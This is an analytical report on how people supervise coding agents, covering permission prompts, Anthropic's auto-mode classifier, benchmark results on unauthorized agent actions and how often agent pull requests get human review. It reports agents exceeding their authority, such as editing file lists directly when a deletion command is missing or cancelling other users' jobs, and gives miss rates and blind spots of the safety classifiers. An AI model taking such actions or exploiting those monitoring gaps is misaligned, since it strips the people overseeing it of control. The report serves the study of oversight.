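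| Turns with an error | Errors the user catches | Turns interrupted | Turns with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 20% | 45% | 9% | 11% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 21% |

A rise from 5% to 9% could mean that users got better at catching errors or that their agents made more of them. Among Anthropic's employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats that fall as good news and the rise among its customers as reassuring. Both interpretations may be right, but Anthropic gives no success rate for the customers in the experience curves to support the second.

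Many interruptions have little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive. In another 14%, users had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. The 17% reflects users' impatience with the agent's speed more than their ability to spot mistakes.

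Some interruptions don't require the user to watch the agent work. In about one in seven of the interrupted turns that Baumann and colleagues recorded, the agent had just finished a plan and was about to carry it out. A user can reject a plan at that point even after spending the previous ten minutes on something else.

The interruption rate also leaves out supervision that doesn't stop the agent. On the public projects, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, ten times as often as they interrupted it. A language model labeled the prompts and agreed with human judges on whether a prompt was a complaint in 79 of 100 test cases, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that people mostly correct an agent after it stops. The median turn lasts 20 seconds, so they seldom have time to do so earlier.

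Others check on the agent when they have a particular question. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people using a tool that displays an agent's actions didn't follow the whole record. One participant liked being able to ask about the current state "without having to stop it", a kind of check that a log of interruptions wouldn't record.

A laboratory experiment gives a better idea of how activity relates to errors caught. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short Python tasks and an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults were silent, meaning the code still passed the supplied tests. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

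Experience with agents made no measurable difference to how often people fixed the silent faults, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who fixed a fault spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. They also went without typing for more of that time, 62% compared with 43%, perhaps because they were reading. Someone counting keystrokes or messages to the agent could have mistaken the more careful people for the less attentive ones.

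The participants in this experiment checked code the agent had already written, so the results may not apply to stopping an agent midway. But they suggest that a person may run hundreds of sessions without becoming good at spotting mistakes.

### What developers say they do

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about habits that logs rarely capture, for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of these respondents, 79% often used Claude Code. All answers were self-reported. The researchers also discarded about two thirds of the 583 submissions, many because they were completed implausibly fast, so the sample is less reliable than its size suggests.

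In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. That figure is consistent with Anthropic's account, but it doesn't measure how often they looked or how much they saw. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command.

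Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not much more careful about its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the less careful reviewers, a difference that could easily be chance. The action most often approved this way was access to the internet or other outside services (36%), and 21% often approved reading passwords and other sensitive files. Reviewing the code afterward may not help here, because an agent can read a password file without leaving any trace of it in the code.

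Experienced users may replace approval with closer monitoring, but Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who grant agents more autonomy protect themselves in some other way. They compared the autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, with how they handled seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. They also compared autonomy with the use of safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can access, and found no significant link in any of the 110 combinations.

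The survey doesn't refute Anthropic's account, since watching the output could make up for reading the prompts less closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that people who watch may read the prompts less closely because they are watching, but leave this for later studies to test. The correlations are also fairly weak, and it is often sensible to approve a familiar, harmless command without studying it.

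Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents weren't more cautious either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failure could injure someone, reported scrutinizing six of the seven types of action less than other developers did.

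Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy people granted, while differences between activities explained about 2%. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic's curves partly reflect which users kept using Claude Code. Since 91% of the respondents used at least two agents, some of Anthropic's "new" users had probably formed their habits on another product.

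Only 9% of the developers surveyed said that cost and usage limits had no effect on how they used agents, and 39% often hit a usage limit before finishing a task. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent was taking too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others.

This is the most direct evidence so far that cost and time shape how people want to supervise agents. However, it is a link between two survey answers, and nobody has shown that these developers watch more closely as a result. The question combined time with budget, so the answers can't separate concern about time from concern about money. A check-in on spending would also help someone who isn't watching, because the agent would stop and wait for them.

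Half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it more tiring to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to report this. Wu and colleagues can't tell whether the tiredness causes the approvals, but the effort of supervising agents could easily make people less careful about it.

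### Reading less over time

People who say they monitor an agent may read little of what it writes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 107 others about how they handle permission requests. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning closely made a person less a user of AI and "more of a maintainer of AI".

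The same respondents could choose several descriptions of how they supervised agents. While 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, so at least ten people must have chosen both. They may watch some tasks and leave others, and 70.1% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. Few respondents therefore fit a single label such as "active monitoring" all the time.

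A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, kept seeing similar requests and said, "So after that, I stopped caring". In Anthropic's logs, this person would look the same as someone who turned on auto-approve to watch the whole run more closely, because both appear as experienced users who no longer approve each step. Respondents probably also overstated how careful they were a little, since 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully.

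In the Python experiment, attention seemed to fade within a single session. Participants fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when they had completed one faultless task in between. With so few cases this is only a hint, but several interviewees in the permission study described relaxing in a similar way over weeks, after an agent had done well a few times.

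### More agents than one person can watch

Anthropic's account of experienced users best fits people who run one agent at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to measure how many agents people run at once. In the week before June 11, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two turns in parallel. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never did, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point.

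OpenAI's staff are an unusual group because they have expert knowledge of the models and no limits on using them. The median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours a day, which one person could still watch. At the 99th percentile, agents ran for a combined 71 hours or so a day. That equals about nine agents running constantly through an eight-hour working day, and if some ran overnight, nobody was watching them.

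The heaviest users have the strongest reason to leave any one agent unwatched, because so many others need their attention. They may still interrupt often, stopping an agent when they return to it and find it has gone wrong. Johnston and colleagues report run times and how many agents people run in parallel, but no interruption rates, so it isn't known whether people stop each agent less often as they run more of them.

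## Claude Code's test of whether people catch dangerous commands

Researchers can learn which errors people miss by planting errors in a test, but not from a log of interruptions. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of this kind that used the permission prompts in Claude Code. It announced the results together with a new default for most plans, auto mode, in which a second model handles the approvals.

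### How rarely people refuse

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, though. OpenAI's Codex has an automatic reviewer that does a similar job to auto mode. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, it approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and boredom can't explain that rate because the reviewer is a model. Plans also give people more to disagree with. A developer might reject a plan because she prefers another design, but she has little reason to refuse a command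 that runs the tests.

People's settings are better evidence that they want to stop answering prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered anything run through Python or Node, which allows almost any command. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had a similar rule for Python. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that people haven't already turned off.

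Users can miss a dangerous command even when they're paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information about what the command would do. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" permits whatever that script contains, however carefully she reads the prompt.

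### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

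The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. They overlapped on 137 commands. Auto mode blocked another 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

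If each command had needed approval from both the human and auto mode, 943 of the 1,053 would have been blocked. Adding the human to auto mode would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People were also worse at catching the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They refused only six of those 116 commands (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the ones it blocked. If people and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some dangerous commands were probably harder than others for both people and the model to recognize.

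These rates give a rough idea of when a prompt is worth a developer's time. Suppose she needs ten seconds to read one, which costs 25 cents at $1.50 a minute, and a dangerous command would do $2,000 of damage. If she does as well as the testers and nothing else checks the commands, prompts pay for themselves when at least one command in about 1,100 is dangerous. If auto mode also checks every command, prompts pay for themselves only when at least one command in about 46 is dangerous, and few people would keep using an agent with that rate.

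The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue and with older research on vigilance. But if the early rate had held throughout, the testers would still have caught only about 17% overall, instead of 13.6%, so fatigue from the session explains only a small part of what they missed. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "approve", or they may not have understood the commands. Earlier research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that showing people a permission request didn't ensure that they understood it.

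Each tester saw one planted command, so the early and late rates also come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

### What the testers had at stake

The testers were working in someone else's environment, so they could reasonably assume that nothing there mattered. They had less reason to stop a dangerous command than a developer whose own database it would erase. This probably made them less careful than they would be at work. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

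Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands on their own projects as they did in the test, they would catch about 41%, less than half of auto mode's rate. The test is weaker evidence of how well people supervise in general, because each person saw only one planted command. The result could mean that everyone catches about one in seven, or that one person in seven reads carefully and the rest read nothing. A company could put careful readers in charge of the riskiest work only in the second case.

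Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode raised false alarms in the experiment. This matters because a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's engineering article gives a false alarm rate for auto mode, but it comes from different data.

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, writes that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review "on every measure we tested". However, only the tester experiment and a comparison of real sessions included people. The outside security firms Anthropic hired tested auto mode against attacks but did not have people review the same actions.

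Willison (2026) found the case against constant prompts convincing, but noted that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, agrees that people can't reliably approve every action. It recommends hard limits on what an agent can reach, which work the same way every time, unlike a model's judgment.

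### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without a check. These edits are allowed because developers can normally undo them with version control. Auto mode still applies narrow rules the user has written, such as one that allows a particular test command, but ignores broad ones that would allow arbitrary code to run. A model that Anthropic calls the classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and the use of outside services.

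The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, reducing interruptions from about 850 to 40.

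The second stage also lets some dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%, or about nine cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any harm that nobody noticed. The later experiment's miss rate of 11% isn't evidence of improvement, because it used different commands.

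In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. One user, for example, had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), which doesn't give permission to overwrite the code's history with a forced update.

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the output of its tools. Claude's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. But the classifier may also lack facts it needs. If Claude cancels job "abc123", for instance, the classifier's input may not show whose job it was.

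When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once she approves an action. In a scripted run there may be nobody to ask, in which case the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working.

### From an option to the default

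At first, users had to turn on auto mode. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, argued that frequent prompts made it impossible to start a large task and walk away. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would also start in auto mode. Users can choose another mode, and companies can turn auto mode off.

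Auto mode makes it much easier to leave an agent alone. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually opens three or four sessions in auto mode and checks on them when needed. He once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. With manual approval, the agent would have stopped at the first permission request after he went to bed.

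Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the systems that customers use. Chad Kunsman, who works on cloud systems at the software company Gusto, turns off auto mode for such sensitive work and checks each action himself.

The advice to switch to manual review for risky jobs is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. It makes sense if someone who chooses manual review for one risky job reads much more carefully than the people in the experiment did. That seems likely, but the experiment didn't test it.

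### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how much harm Claude had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm rated at least seven out of ten, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

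Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If 100 sessions in each mode did serious harm, and the systems flagged about 1,590 manual sessions and 4,170 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. The systems might well flag more sessions in auto mode, because Claude does more between interruptions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged or what share of all sessions they were.

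Users also chose which mode to work in. A developer who followed Anthropic's advice would have approved actions by hand on a production database, where serious harm is possible, and used auto mode for safer jobs. Manual sessions would then look worse even if people reviewed the actions very well. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the tester experiment is much stronger evidence.

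### Dangers that depend on what the user meant

The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, but many actions are harmful only because the user didn't want them. Auto mode has done much worse on these in outside tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague requests, such as one to cancel an old job on a shared computer cluster where similar jobs belonged to other people. Of 142 unsafe actions, 115 (81%) went ahead.

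Auto mode never checked 51 of those 115, because they were edits to files in the project folder. For instance, when Claude couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it sometimes edited the list of files directly. The classifier approved the other 64, out of 91 unsafe actions it checked. Ji and colleagues caution that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, since they designed the tasks to be ambiguous.

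*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports November tests of newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Alibaba's Qwen Code, on the same tasks.

| Agent | Unauthorized actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
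| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

In 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions, the agent broke only rules that the user had never stated, such as a rule against deleting other people's files. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests and reran the checkers on the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26%. False alarms also fell. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, none attempted an unauthorized action.

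Stronger checking models didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code missed only one action in 24, but that was because the model refused to carry out the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

OpenAI reports very different results for Codex. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and an automatic reviewer judges its requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer rejected seven, and Codex stopped to ask the user after only three of those rejections. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent went too far. Yang and colleagues found that it missed 93% in their own tests. They tested a later version, but the gap comes mostly from the choice of cases, so a catch rate means little without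 a description of the cases tested.

A user has an advantage over the classifier because she knows which jobs and files are hers. She might refuse a command that a model would classify as ordinary, and a test with clearly dangerous commands can't measure this. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues gave the same decisions to people, so it is unclear how often users would notice. Their results suggest that a developer should write a sentence about what an agent may touch before leaving it alone.

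### People who saw fewer prompts

The closest thing to a replication of Anthropic's experiment is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that exceeded the request.

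That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's test, but the task was much easier. The prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and participants spent less than two and a half minutes on their decisions. Some participants may also have been happy with some of the out-of-bounds actions. For example, 30 of 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the out-of-bounds actions.

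Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. In a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of those excessive actions. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, saw about 11 prompts each, and blocked about 40%. They mostly chose rules requiring the assistant to ask first, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, which makes the comparison less reliable, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people will read prompts carefully if they see only a few.

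### A model of a reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to ask how many actions a system should send to a person who gets tired. The chance that the reviewer judges an action correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C, the reviewer makes no mistakes. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, it is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

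Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, 83 of which he had labeled as dangerous or in need of approval. A model scored each action for risk. Actions scoring above a set threshold went to the reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. Setting the threshold too high lets dangerous actions run without review, while setting it too low uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless actions before the dangerous ones arrive.

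| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that pass at the best share | Dangerous actions that pass when all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions get through when the system sends 64% of all actions to the reviewer, and about 47 get through when it sends everything.

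This is a simulation, and Turan assumed the shape of the curve instead of fitting it to data from people. Any model with a reviewer who tires this quickly will probably show that too many reviews do harm, so the result illustrates the argument but doesn't test it. Two thirds of the simulated actions also counted as dangerous, while nearly all actions in ordinary use are harmless.

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. Their catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, but even at the start it was far below that of the fresh reviewer in Turan's model, who catches every one. If real users resemble these testers, limiting the number of prompts would help much less than it does in the model, because people would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

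### What EU law expects of a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also calls for companies to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

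Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where people use it. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, though for some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It sets no minimum catch rate, but a company that relied on permission prompts alone would struggle to call its oversight effective if people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. A company that used something like auto mode instead would still have to make sure a person could follow the system's work and step in.

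Most coding agents fall outside Article 14, because writing software isn't in itself a high-risk use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, so an agent that screened job applicants would normally count. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

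## Background agents at Cognition and the review that follows

An agent that seldom stops for permission can work overnight, and Cognition built its background agent, Devin, for such work. In Anthropic's promotional customer story *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, Cognition's senior vice president of research, recalls telling Devin at bedtime not to stop until he woke up. Devin was still making progress eight hours later. Alberti says that agents using earlier models stayed on task for a couple of minutes, or perhaps an hour.

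Hardly anyone could justify watching such a run. At $1.50 a minute, eight hours of a developer's attention costs $720. If the agent uses 30 cents of tokens a minute, as in the fast mode example, the whole run costs $144, so watching would cost five times as much as she could lose in tokens. She has to supervise the agent through the instructions she writes beforehand and her review of the pull request in the morning.

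### Sevenfold growth in pull requests

Cognition's engineers use Devin on their own code, and early in 2026 they began using it much more. In Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, a podcast episode with Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan, the host says Devin made 16% of the commits (saved sets of code changes) in the company's repositories in January and 80% in March. Yan says merged pull requests grew sevenfold over "two months, three months, something like that", while the number of engineers grew by "10% or something". These are loose spoken estimates. By May, Cognition was saying that Devin wrote 89% of its code, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026). Share of code and share of commits are slightly different measures, since a commit can contain one line or thousands.

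With seven times as many pull requests and 1.1 times as many engineers, there are about 6.4 times as many pull requests per engineer. An engineer who used to review two a day, at 20 minutes each, spent 40 minutes a day on review. Still spending 20 minutes on each, that engineer would now need about four and a quarter hours a day.

But Yan may have meant something narrower. The episode's notes attribute the sevenfold growth to Devin's pull requests, which fits the commit figures better. Devin made 16 of every 100 commits in January. If its output grew sevenfold, to 112, and that was 80% of the March total, then the total was 140, and the engineers' own commits fell from 84 to 28. If the total had grown sevenfold instead, the engineers would have written two thirds more code themselves while looking after 35 times as much of Devin's, which seems unlikely. On the narrower reading, output per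 engineer rose by only about 27%, and the reviewer needs 51 minutes a day. These estimates use commits as a stand-in for pull requests and assume that the growth figure and the commit shares cover the same months.

Her work would still change a good deal. In January, about one pull request in six came from Devin, so she reviewed one of Devin's roughly every three days. By March she would review two of them a day, with no colleague behind the code to explain it.

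### What gives way

A company whose output per engineer really did grow 6.4 times would have to review differently. The simplest outcome is a queue. If the reviewer sets aside four hours a day, she can finish 12 reviews, but almost 13 requests arrive, so the backlog never stops growing. Delays become serious well before that point. When requests arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the average time from submission to finished review is roughly

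1 / (c − a)

days, where c is the number she can review in a day and a is the number that arrive. With c at 12, the average is a sixth of a day when six requests arrive daily and a full day when 11 do.

She could also read faster. If she reviews for two hours a day, she has nine and a half minutes for each pull request. Data from the analytics company Faros AI suggest that reviewers do something like this. Farrag's *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) summarizes the company's 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, their pull requests were 154% larger on average, and review time rose by 91%. If review time means the time spent reading each pull request, reviewers spent about 25% less time per line. If it also includes time in the queue, they may have read even faster.

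Bug counts in those teams were 9% higher, far less than the increase in merged work. This favors AI-heavy teams, although the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other differences between teams. The data also predate the models of December 2025. Cole Murray, who created the open-source background agent OpenInspect and appears in the same episode as Yan, says those models made it practical to go from a written specification to a finished pull request with little help.

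Smaller pieces of work are easier to check. In July 2026 Cognition announced that Devin would split large changes into a "stack" of small pull requests, each building on the one before. Cognition's *Introducing Stacked PRs in Devin* (2026) gives the example of a login system with 2,942 changed lines in 47 files, which becomes five pull requests of roughly 400 to 800 lines. The total amount of reading stays about the same, but the reviewer can object to the first pull request before she has read the other four, and Devin then adjusts the ones that build on it. She can also stop after one pull request and come back later without losing her place.

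The fourth possibility is to have AI review the work. Devin's review tool comments on Devin's pull requests, and Devin decides which comments to act on. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a mid-sized company where managers demanded twice the output with the help of AI. The review load grew along with the output, and AI review largely replaced human review.

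AI reviewers still miss most defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a November benchmark built from real defects, tested eight review agents and one commercial product, and the best found about a third of the known defects. If three such reviewers made their mistakes independently, they would together find about 70%. They would probably find fewer, because models trained in similar ways tend to overlook similar things. People aren't reliably better. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 39% of the silent faults, but those faults were different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

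Finally, a developer can run fewer agents. If she has time for six careful reviews a day, a seventh pull request only lengthens the queue. Farrag makes the same point with the theory of constraints, a management idea that speeding up one step of a process achieves nothing if a later step is the bottleneck. On this view, a developer should base the number of agents on how much she can review, not on how many her computer or budget allows.

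### How often anyone reviews the code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular public GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and other agents were the only reviewers for most of the rest. By the study's counts, a person reviewed about 16% of the total. Pull requests that were reviewed received two or three comments on average.

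*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports less alarming figures. In the average project, 34.5% of agents' pull requests were merged without human review, compared with 30.5% of people's. Averaging by project stops a few very busy projects from dominating the result, which may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Reviewers still discussed agents' work less, leaving no comments on 50.2% of agents' pull requests, compared with 37.9% of people's. Agents' pull requests were also less likely to receive more than 20 comments per thousand changed lines (27.8%, compared with 34.5% of people's).

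These rates depend on who counts as the author. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a change, reads it and merges it. If the agent counts as the author, she is an independent reviewer, but if it counts as her tool, she has approved her own work and nobody else has looked at it. *3100 Opinions* finds that independent review has become more common if agents count as authors and has declined sharply if they count as tools.

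Colleagues seem to look more closely at work when no person is named as its author. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI received no outside review or comment. Of the pull requests submitted by AI alone, only 1.3% were closed without any comment or review. Project members may trust a colleague to have checked the agent's work, which is reasonable only if the colleague actually checked it.

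More recent figures come from the *Coding Agents Index* (2026) by Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents on public GitHub. The table shows its results for merged pull requests from July 16 to August 14, 2026. The review column covers only projects that belong to an organization or have at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

| Agent | Reviewed by another person | Median time to merge | Changes a test file |
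|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 79.5% | 25 minutes | 20.8% |
| Cursor | 70.7% | 47 minutes | 40% |
| Claude Code | 44.4% | 20 minutes | 47.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 32% | 20 minutes | 62.5% |
| Devin | 32% | 22 minutes | 40.8% |
| ZCode | 13.3% | 13 minutes | 55.8% |

Across all agents, 54.5% of the 268 pull requests in such projects had no human reviewer. For May and early June, Amplifying (2026) puts the figure at 44.3% of 230. The rise could be the start of a trend, but the samples are small and the mix of agents may have changed. Such figures can also change quickly. For a sample only two weeks later, Amplifying's *Devin* (2026) puts the human review rate for Devin's pull requests in these projects at 51.6%, up from 32%. The rate was 18.3% across all projects in that sample, including many that probably have only one developer.

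Devin's unreviewed pull requests took a median of 20 minutes to merge, compared with almost two hours for those with a human reviewer. Twenty minutes is enough to read a small change properly but not one with thousands of lines. Someone may also have read the code without leaving a record on GitHub, so these figures probably understate how much people review Devin's work.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of back-and-forth for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

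Less is known about the faults that review misses. *Agent leaderboard* (2026), from Greptile, a company that sells AI code review, reports that Codex had the lowest revert rate in April, with developers undoing 1.19 of every 1,000 merged pull requests. This is only partly reassuring, because a revert requires someone to notice the fault and decide to undo the whole change, and developers often fix a bug with another change instead. Merge rates are an even weaker measure of quality. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that teams merged 81.2% of agents' pull requests when one person handled them and 80.3% when several did. The extra people may have added nothing, or they may have had faults corrected before the merge.

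### How people read finished work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, who talked more about reviewing finished work than about any other kind of oversight. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how the code worked. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where mistakes mattered little.

Many relied on shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, since test results are much quicker to read than code. One thought people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. Several checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the output for anything odd, such as a function that seemed unnecessary. When they didn't know the subject well, they often simply trusted the agent. One developer, who had not known the programming language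 Go a month earlier, shipped a feature in it after reviewing all the lines and finding that they "looked legit".

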